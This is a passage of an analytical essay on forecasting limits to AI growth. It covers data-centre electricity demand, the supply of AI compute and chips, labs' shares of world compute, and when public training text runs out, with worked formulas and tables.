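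Infrastructure and energy costs restrain growth through two balancing loops. Experience weakens both loops by making data centres cheaper and more efficient. Lower energy use per unit of computing therefore reduces electricity use directly but increases it through rebound. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports that, in one test, a fourfold fall in AI's energy intensity barely changed projected global warming, and attributes this to rebound. But AI's direct contribution to warming by 2100 is only about 0.1°C in the model, so even a large cut in electricity use would have had little effect on temperature.

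Because of these loops, efficiency alone may not end the surge, but they don't determine when it will end. In the baseline, data centres use about 810 TWh in 2026 and nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100, an average growth rate of 2.8% a year. Growth must therefore fall far below the 17% of 2025, and it does so largely because the modellers assume that computing per unit of output will saturate as AI spreads to sectors where it is less useful. The starting level is also doubtful, since 810 TWh is 67% above the IEA's figure for the previous year. Users of the model can vary the strength of each loop widely, and strong rebound with rapid efficiency gains can produce the same past totals as weak rebound with slow gains.

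### Demand growth as an outside input

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, also use system dynamics but leave these loops out of the calculation. They set growth in energy demand from outside, at 15% a year for AI and 2% for everything else, and ask when it would reach physical limits. If demand starts at D₀ and grows at rate r, it reaches a maximum supply S after

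t = ln(S/D₀)/r

The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 5.5 million exajoules (EJ) a year (S), where 1 EJ is 278 TWh. The calculation takes the world's present energy demand (D₀) as 633 EJ a year, so ln(S/D₀) is 9.1. At 15% annual growth, demand would equal that sunlight in 61 years. The same approach gives dates for other limits.

| Limit | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
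| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat that brings the Earth's surface to 100°C | 333 | 67 |
| All deuterium, a fusion fuel, in the oceans | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's entire output | 1,020 | 204 |

The 15% column applies AI's growth rate to all the world's energy use, although data centres account for only about 1.5% of the world's electricity use. Nachtrieb and Smith attribute all of that 1.5% to AI, but the IEA attributes only about a third of data centres' electricity use to AI-focused sites. Data centres used 485 TWh (1.7 EJ) in 2025. If that demand grew at 15% a year, it would take about 100 years to equal the sunlight reaching the Earth, instead of the 61 years calculated from total energy use. The paper's simulation does track AI separately, and it shows solar panels covering the Earth's surface by about 2100.

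Because of the logarithm, the size of the limit matters much less than the growth rate. A limit a thousand times larger would delay the date by only 46 years at 15% growth, while halving the growth rate would double the time to reach the limit. The model's upper bound is therefore robust, and growth at 15% a year cannot continue on Earth for much more than a century. The model cannot predict whether growth will slow in 2030 or 2090, because it assumes a constant growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith discuss several factors that could slow AI's growth much earlier, including higher electricity prices and a shortage of training data, but their equations include none of them.

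A forecast for the next few years needs limits that could take effect in that time. *Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, includes grid constraints in a system dynamics model of data centres, so that growth can cause its own slowdown. The laboratory's model leaves out such constraints. Under its forecast, Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres will need 148 GW of grid connections by 2030, which means adding an average of 17.4 GW a year. If connections grew by the same percentage each year, additions would rise from about 10 GW in 2025 to 27 GW in 2030.

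Suppose utilities can connect at most 15 GW a year, which would also limit how many AI chips companies can run. Growth would then follow the forecast exactly until 2027 and become linear in 2028, and data centres would have about 126 GW in 2030. Before 2028, the limit would be visible only in the utilities' building plans.

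## The supply of computing power for AI

The forecasts of data centres' electricity use depend on how many AI chips companies buy. Developers use the computing power of these chips, or compute, to train AI models and then to run them for users. Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Compute has grown exponentially for more than a decade, but estimates of its growth rate have ranged from 2.5-fold to more than 11-fold a year, depending on the period and what analysts counted.

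### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. The fitted exponential doubled every 3.4 months, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. At the two-year doubling of Moore's law for computer chips, compute would have grown only sevenfold over the whole period.

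Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, objected that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. The cost of the largest run grows at the rate of its compute divided by the yearly improvement in compute per dollar. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. With that figure,

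yearly growth in cost = 11.5/1.3 = 8.8

If the largest training run of 2018 cost $10 million, a run that followed the trend would cost $1 trillion a little over five years later.

The trend ended much sooner than that. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly twice OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months between the two, GPT-3 would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Carey was right that the growth could not last, but GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, not billions, so the cost limit does not explain why the growth stopped when it did.

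A better explanation is that the fitted rate was never typical. OpenAI fitted it to only 15 systems, ending with AlphaGo Zero, whose training run was exceptionally large for its time. A larger set of systems from 2012 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, or 4.3-fold growth a year. Before 2012, compute doubled about every two years, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have missed the acceleration that came with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

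### Training runs that outsiders cannot measure

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This uncertainty compounds, so over five years the interval implies an increase of between about 1,000-fold and nearly 7,800-fold. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

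The confidence interval also assumes that the individual estimates are unbiased. Most leading companies no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

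Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would put the largest run of mid-2026 at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 25 times the compute of those Claude models. The trend could still hold, because it tracks the largest runs rather than the best models. The Claude figure also covers only most of the models, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's biggest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic may also be unusual, since its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

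Errors in the estimates distort the growth rate only if their proportional size changes over time. If every estimate since 2020 is three times too high, correcting them lowers the line on a logarithmic chart but does not change its slope. If instead the estimates were correct in 2023 but five times too high by 2026, the growth rate would be wrong. Apparent growth of fivefold a year would multiply compute by 125 over those three years, but true growth would be only 25-fold, or 2.9-fold a year. Growth in training compute could therefore have slowed considerably without the slowdown appearing in public estimates.

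### Chips sold and chips in use

Chip sales are easier to follow, because AI chip makers publish their revenue. Epoch AI converts sales of different chips into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated the market in 2023 and 2024, based on their peak speed in 8-bit calculations. It then adds up all sales to date without subtracting retired chips, on the grounds that most chips last several years and older ones are a small part of such a fast-growing total.

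By January 2026 that total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only about 2.5-fold a year since the start of 2024.

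The two rates differ mainly because one describes a stock and the other a flow. The table below uses Nvidia's sales to show how far they can diverge. It adds up Epoch AI's estimates for the company's individual chips, in thousands of H100-equivalents, with each quarter's year-on-year growth in brackets.

| Quarter | Sold in the quarter | Sold since the start of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2022 | 74 | 192 |
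| Third quarter of 2023 | 343 (4.6-fold) | 915 (4.8-fold) |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 832 (2.4-fold) | 3,451 (3.8-fold) |

By late 2024 the growth rate of sales had fallen by almost half, while the stock was still growing nearly fourfold. The stock's growth rate is slightly overstated because the table leaves out chips sold before 2022, but a general formula gives a similar result.

With F for yearly sales and S for the stock, the stock grows at the rate F/S. If sales have long been growing at a continuous rate g, S equals F/g and the stock grows at g too. When the growth of sales drops to a lower rate h, neither F nor S jumps, so the stock is still growing at g. After t years it is

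S(t) = F₀/g + F₀(e^(ht) − 1)/h

where F₀ is the level of sales when they slowed. For sixfold growth g is ln 6, or 1.79, and for 2.5-fold growth h is ln 2.5, or 0.92.

| Year after the slowdown | Growth of sales | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Year before | 6.0-fold | 6.0-fold |
| 1 | 2.5-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 2 | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 3 | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 4 | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |

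If sales growth slowed at the start of 2024, the formula gives 2.9-fold growth of the stock in 2025 and 2.7-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimates are about threefold and 2.6-fold. A forecaster who followed only the stock would have seen it grow almost fourfold in 2024, faster than its later average of 3.3-fold, although the slowdown in sales had already begun.

Sales figures were much less useful for predicting the surge of 2023. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, Nvidia's sales in the same data rose by only 8%, from 71,000 to 77,000 H100-equivalents. Extending that pace gives about 90,000 for the last quarter of 2023, when the company sold 450,000. Extending the new 4.6-fold growth would then have overestimated sales, giving nearly 1.6 million for the third quarter of 2024, almost twice the actual figure.

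Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. The change analysts are looking for is small compared with the effects of product cycles. Sales that grow 2.5-fold a year rise by 26% a quarter, and sales that double every year rise by 19%, but the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom ships for Google doubled in a single quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and a shift to more powerful chips accounted for the rest.

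### Growth in different measures

An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic capacity, but an AI model in use is often limited by other things. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which may take longer than the calculations. Large models are also spread across many chips, which have to exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index, introduced in November 2026, that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

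The measured growth of AI computing power depends considerably on the index used. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in one year the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. Epoch AI also finds that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can read data from memory, has grown between 4.0-fold and 4.5-fold a year. It reports that the record for the most computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

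| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold |
| Total memory bandwidth of AI chips | 4.0- to 4.5-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of all chips sold, since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of all chips sold, latest year | 2.6-fold |
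| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

An analyst in late 2026 could therefore use good data to support the claim that growth in the supply of compute had slowed, or that it was faster than ever. Raw compute is the better guide to how much training the world's chips can do, while the index is better for estimating how many agents they can run.

These growth rates cannot all continue. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of those chips nearly doubles every year, unless each run lasts longer or uses its chips more efficiently.

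### Memory, packaging, power and money

An AI chip has several parts from different suppliers. The logic die does the calculations. Beside it sit stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can deliver data to the die very quickly. Advanced packaging is the process that joins them on a shared base. Output depends on whichever of these is scarcest:

finished chips = the smallest of (dies available, memory available/memory per chip, packaging capacity)

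If suppliers could make enough dies for 10 million chips, enough memory for 7 million and enough packaging for 6 million, the industry could produce only 6 million chips, and more die factories would not raise output. Expanding packaging by half would raise output only to 7 million, because memory would then be the limit. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were packaging and memory, not logic dies. A forecaster who counted only die factories would have overestimated supply.

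Finished chips also need electricity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Capacity grew about threefold a year, while computing power grew about fourfold a year, from 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the two years. Computing power grew faster because better chips cut the power needed per H100-equivalent from about 2 kW to 1.1 kW.

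OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, the company must add about 5 GW a year. That is more than a quarter of the 17.4 GW in new grid connections that Smith and colleagues expect all American data centres to need each year. The pace of new connections therefore also limits how fast compute can grow.

Money may run short before electricity does. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building. Epoch AI found the date by extending the two trends until they crossed, which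 is a simple way to combine curve fitting with a limit.

The limit is soft, since lenders can fund a profitable industry's growth for years. The size of the economy is a firmer limit. AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. At 70% annual growth, it would reach 10% in a little over four years if world output stayed the same.

Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. If spending became flat after a period of 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, and each dollar still bought 30% more computing power every year, sales of computing power would grow 1.3-fold a year. By the formula for stocks and flows, the world's total computing power would double in the first year, grow 1.7-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

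The 30% figure is approximate. Combined with 70% growth in spending, it implies that the computing power of new chips should grow 2.2-fold a year, but it grew 2.7-fold in 2025. An analyst who calculated supply from these two rates would have forecast too sharp a slowdown.

### A lab's share of the world's compute

The leading AI developers do not yet use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the computing power in operation, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%, and the five best-supplied developers had less than half. Most of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The leading developers can therefore increase their computing power faster than the chip industry grows by taking a larger share, but only until they have nearly all of it.

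If a lab's compute grows by a factor a each year and the world's by a factor w, the lab's share is multiplied by a/w each year. Starting from a share s, it reaches a cap c after

years left = ln(c/s)/ln(a/w)

Epoch AI's example treats OpenAI and Anthropic as one group with a 20% share, growing fourfold a year while the world's compute triples. Their share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years. It reaches 80% after

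ln(0.8/0.2)/ln(4/3) = 1.386/0.288 = 4.8 years

From then on the group cannot grow much faster than the world total. Epoch AI made this calculation in May 2026 and expected the world's compute to grow about threefold that year. Its later estimate of 2.6-fold growth for the year to mid-2026 shortens the time left, as does a lower cap, which may be more realistic if Google and Meta keep most of their own chips.

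| Present share and cap | World compute grows 3-fold | World compute grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, cap of 80% | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 15%, cap of 80% | 5.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 20%, cap of 50% | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 15%, cap of 50% | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |

The calculation is more sensitive to the growth rates than to the cap, because it depends on the small difference between the two rates. Neither rate is well established. Epoch AI calls its estimates of the labs' compute tentative and warns that two or three years of data are too few to establish a stable trend.

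The formula also treats the world's growth as independent of the labs, though they are among its largest customers. With a 20% share growing fourfold and a total growing threefold, everyone else's compute must be growing 2.75-fold. Suppose that chipmakers expand to meet the labs' extra demand and everyone else keeps that pace. The ratio of the labs' compute to everyone else's then rises from 1:4 to 4:1, which is an 80% share, in

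ln 16/ln(4/2.75) = 7.4 years

By that time the world's compute would be growing 3.75-fold a year. The main question is therefore whether chip production can speed up. Epoch AI calculates that to sustain fourfold growth after the labs have used up their headroom, investment would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

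A curve fitted to a lab's own compute could not reveal this limit in advance, because growth would remain exactly fourfold until the cap and then drop to the world's rate, much like the S-curve in which damping begins only halfway to the ceiling. The warning has to come from the world total, or from prices and contracts. Some of these signs have already appeared. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power that included all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Such a deal raises one lab's share of the world's supply without increasing that supply.

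### Forecasts of supply and their results

Some forecasters predicted a slowdown in chip sales too early. The research firm Omdia put the market for AI data-centre chips at $78 billion in 2024 and forecast $151 billion for 2029, with a "distinct inflection point" in 2026, according to UKTIN's *Omdia*. It expected new applications to replace adoption of the technology as the source of growth. That shift was plausible, but the forecast implied growth of only 14% a year after several years in which the market had multiplied.

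Omdia (2025) raised its figure for 2024 to $123 billion and expected $207 billion in 2025, well above its previous forecast for 2029. Its new forecast for 2030 was $286 billion, or growth of 7% a year from the 2025 level. As with the IEA's solar scenarios, new data raised the starting level, but the forecast remained nearly flat after that. Recorded sales of computing power show no clear turn up to mid-2026.

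*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, started from a fitted trend of fourfold growth a year in training compute. It then assessed separately whether power, chip production, training data or delays in moving data between chips would stop that trend before the end of the decade. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly the size the trend projected for 2030, would probably be feasible by then.

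The parts of this forecast that can be checked have held up well so far. Epoch AI named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main near-term constraints on chip production, and they were the bottlenecks in 2025. It also expected single data-centre sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, already has a capacity of about 1.1 GW.

It also estimated that chipmakers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Companies had bought roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. If that stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 900 million by the end of 2029, and a training run using 100 million would take 11% of the stock. OpenAI's share is already about that large, although the company also needs chips to do research and serve its users.

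The forecast for training runs themselves is harder to judge. Grok 4 was almost exactly on the trend of fourfold growth a year, if the trend starts from Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023. The largest run must grow 400-fold from Grok 4 in five and a half years, or about threefold a year, to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. The forecast could therefore still prove correct if growth slowed moderately.

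But Epoch AI forecast how large a training run would be possible, and developers may choose smaller runs. If they can advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Anthropic did in 2026, they may use their chips for experiments and for serving users instead of for one very large run. If the largest run in 2030 were then well below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, that would refute the fitted trend, but it would not show that the study had misjudged the limits.

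## Running out of training data

AI companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Newer models have used far more text in this stage than older ones, while the amount that people publish grows slowly. If both trends continue, companies will eventually have used all the published text.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2022) estimates the stock of public human text, projects the size of training sets and calculates when they would reach the size of that stock. The method combines a structural estimate of the limit with a growth curve.

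### Estimating supply and demand

To estimate how fast the stock grows, they multiplied the world's population, the share of people online (modelled as an S-curve) and the amount an average user writes. They assumed that the output of books, scientific papers and other professional writing grows with the world economy, at about 4% a year. They also made a separate count of high-quality text, which consisted of professional writing and filtered web pages, because developers preferred to train on it.

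They projected demand in two ways. One extended the past growth of training sets, which had doubled in size every 16 months. The other started from projected compute and used scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its training data. Under these laws, the best amount of data for a given compute budget grows with the square root of that budget, so five times the compute calls for 2.2 times the data.

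In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the estimate. They started from an estimated 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web (one token is about 0.8 of an English word), removed low-quality text, and then allowed for training on the rest several times.

| | High-quality text, 2022 version | All text, 2022 version | Usable text, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
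| Stock | 9 trillion words (11 trillion tokens) | 740 trillion words | 300 trillion tokens |
| 90% interval for the stock | 4.6–17 trillion words | 69–71,000 trillion words | 100–1,000 trillion tokens |
| Central date of exhaustion | 2024 | 2032 | 2028 |
| Interval for the date | 2023–2025 (90%) | 2028–2039 (90%) | 2026–2032 (80%) |

The 2022 dates in the table come from the trend in training sets. The compute-based projection gave almost the same date for high-quality text, but 2040 for all text.

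### The crossing time

Suppose that the largest training set now has D₀ tokens and grows by a factor g each year, while the stock S stays fixed. The training set reaches the stock after T years, when D₀g^T = S. Taking logarithms gives the formula that Nachtrieb and Smith applied to energy demand, with ln g in place of r:

T = ln(S/D₀)/ln g

Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the time T for training sets to reach a stock of 300 trillion tokens is ln(300/15)/ln 2.4, or 3.4 years. That gives late 2027, close to the revised paper's central date.

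The date when training data runs out is again insensitive to errors in the limit, which here is the stock of data. If use grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by ln 10/ln g years, or about 2.5 years when g is 2.5. The same error moves the date further when growth is slower.

| Stock, in trillions of tokens | Years left at 2.5-fold growth | Years left at 1.5-fold growth |
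|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 3,000 | 5.8 | 13.1 |

The stock of text is very uncertain. The 2022 paper averaged several estimates of all text, from about 96 trillion words based on the Common Crawl web archive to 146,000 trillion based on recorded speech. The highest estimate is 1,500 times the lowest, but with 2.5-fold growth a year, the projected dates for running out span only eight years.

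Developers' choices about model size also affect when the text runs out. They often overtrain, giving a smaller model more text than the scaling laws recommend, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they use 100 times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, training with the same compute uses ten times as much text. Under the formula, the stock then runs out 2.5 years earlier, and the 2024 paper's own projection moves from 2028 to 2025.

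### When the definition of data changed

Between the two versions, the estimate of usable text rose 30-fold, from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that adds 3.7 years, about as much as the central date moved. Very little of the increase came from newly written text. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models could learn from the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

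Llama 3's training set was larger than the 2022 paper's central estimate of all high-quality text. Training sets therefore passed that estimate in the first half of 2024, almost exactly when the paper had forecast, but kept growing. The estimate no longer reflected the text that developers could use.

That same month, a Stanford report publicised the 2024 date. Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the study's leader expected no real shortage until at least the end of the decade. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, the original forecasters, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), had given only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Readers who took the exhaustion date as the date of a slowdown got a false alarm, but the researchers had not predicted a slowdown.

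### Stretching the existing text

The cheapest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the value of repetition. With U for the number of unique tokens and n for the number of passes,

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15(1 − e^(−(n − 1)/15))]

Training on the same text four times is worth 3.7 times as much as training on it once. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much and 40 passes 14.9 times, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times as much. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the finding as almost no loss up to four passes, useful gains up to about 16 passes and no gains after 40.

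Later experiments found that repeating data can also do harm. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. After too many passes, the models began to overfit, meaning they predicted new text less well. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the scaling law and finds that larger models overfit faster. Strong weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, removed about 70% of the overfitting. Beyond a certain number of passes, though, compute was better used on a larger model.

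A larger model can make up for missing text only to a limited extent. In the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, a model with N parameters and D tokens has an error of

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where E, A and B are constants. If D is fixed, even an infinitely large model removes only the middle term. At the recommended balance of size and data, that term is 45% of the loss above E. With unlimited text, a developer would need about 50 times as much compute for the same improvement. Villalobos and colleagues' 2024 calculation similarly found that enlarging models with a fixed training set could deliver the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before progress levelled off.

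### Replacing human text

Developers can also generate synthetic data, text that AI models write or rephrase, but its quality is the main concern. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* quotes Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, who warned of "model collapse", in which models that learn from AI output get steadily worse. But filtered and targeted synthetic data can be very efficient. Epoch AI argues that better data, much of it synthetic, may explain most of the recent fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, although it isn't sure the figures support this.

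In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of from new human text. A program checks each attempt, which it can do by comparing answers in maths or running tests in coding, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In Patel's 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas said that the method had "finally worked" for language models, with conclusive results only in maths and competitive programming.

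Scale AI, which supplies training data to several developers, said in February 2026 that over half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) also reports the company's view that skills learned this way transfer only partly to new situations. Developers therefore need many purpose-built practice environments and a lot of compute to run models' attempts in them.

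Private text is a large reserve that developers have barely used. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects the idea that AI has run out of data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Even if developers could use all of it, this text would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half. The text is also scattered among competing companies, and training on it would violate users' privacy.

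### Signs that text became scarce

By 2026 AI companies were paying for text they had once collected for free. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block AI companies' crawlers, that News Corp has licensing agreements worth about $400 million, and that Reddit receives about $60 million a year. According to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, AI companies have been ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time.

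These purchases suggest a shortage of good text rather than of text in general. At 100,000 words per book, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the estimated stock, which is too little to justify buying them to postpone the crossing date.

Shortages are also worse in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that China plans to build national datasets by 2028 and that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content. That share of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens is under 7 trillion, less than half of Llama 3's training set. Text in other languages can fill part of the gap.

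When the 2024 paper was published, AI companies spent far more on compute than on data. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the main bottleneck. Exame cites industry reports that data accounts for up to 30% of the training cost of some advanced models. Data has become expensive, but by this test it is not yet the main bottleneck.

### Whether progress slowed

Demand for training text has probably fallen below the forecast path. If the largest training set grew 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's, it would reach about 150 trillion tokens in December 2026. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and the recommended ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model of that size would need at most 18 trillion tokens. If Anthropic used ten times the recommended ratio, as Meta did with Llama 3, the model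 would need up to 58 trillion. Developers' largest models may need more.

Pretraining progress did stall for a time at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company published its base models' pretraining loss, which measures prediction error (lower is better). The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

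Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in ever-larger pretraining runs to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models, though a shortage of text could also have caused it. The loss then fell steeply in 2026, from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. The supply of human text therefore did not set a fixed limit on pretraining, at least for code. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so the figures do not show whether models improved as much at predicting ordinary prose.

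Capability kept rising while pretraining loss was flat. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's pretraining losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o1 and o3 models had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, but further training with reinforcement learning made them far more capable. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A forecaster who watched only pretraining would have seen a plateau while capability growth was speeding up.

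The evidence from 2026 also points away from a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

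### A real limit or a false ceiling

One interpretation is that the limit in the model was real and developers responded to it. Human text is finite, training repeatedly on the same text has diminishing returns, and companies now pay for access to good writing. The 2024 paper predicted that scarcity would attract investment in synthetic data and data efficiency, and that those efforts would succeed. On this view, continued progress does not mean the forecast failed.

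The opposing interpretation is that the supply of public text never capped capability, because developers can work around it. Public text is one input among several, and the table shows large gains with no improvement in predicting text. Developers also adopted reinforcement learning before they had used up the amount of usable text estimated in 2024, and they had reasons besides a shortage of text, since it taught models to carry out tasks.

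The timing favours the second interpretation for the years up to 2026. The first may still be right in fields where programs cannot check answers, such as much of history or law, because developers there depend more on human writing and judgement. No developer is known to have had enough compute to use 300 trillion tokens but been unable to find that many, so the 2024 limit, whose forecast window runs until 2032, remains untested.

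### Adding substitution to the model

A structural model could replace the fixed stock with an effective stock that includes substitutes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides a starting point with a function η (eta) that converts each repeated, paraphrased or distilled token into its equivalent in fresh text. Distilled tokens come from a stronger teacher model. If η is 0.5 for paraphrases, 200 trillion paraphrased tokens add 100 trillion to the effective stock.

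If this stock grows by a factor s each year, the crossing time becomes

T = ln(S/D₀)/ln(g/s)

The table starts from 300 trillion tokens and a training set of 15 trillion that grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth of the effective stock | Years until the training set reaches it |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.9 |
| 2-fold | 13.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Never |

A single tenfold increase in the stock adds 2.5 years to the time left, but doubling the stock every year adds ten. In a system dynamics model, s would depend on a balancing loop in which scarcity raises the price of text and the higher price attracts investment in substitutes. The loop needs a delay because developers take time to find methods that work. If the delay is longer than the time left, training sets stop growing for a while and then start again.

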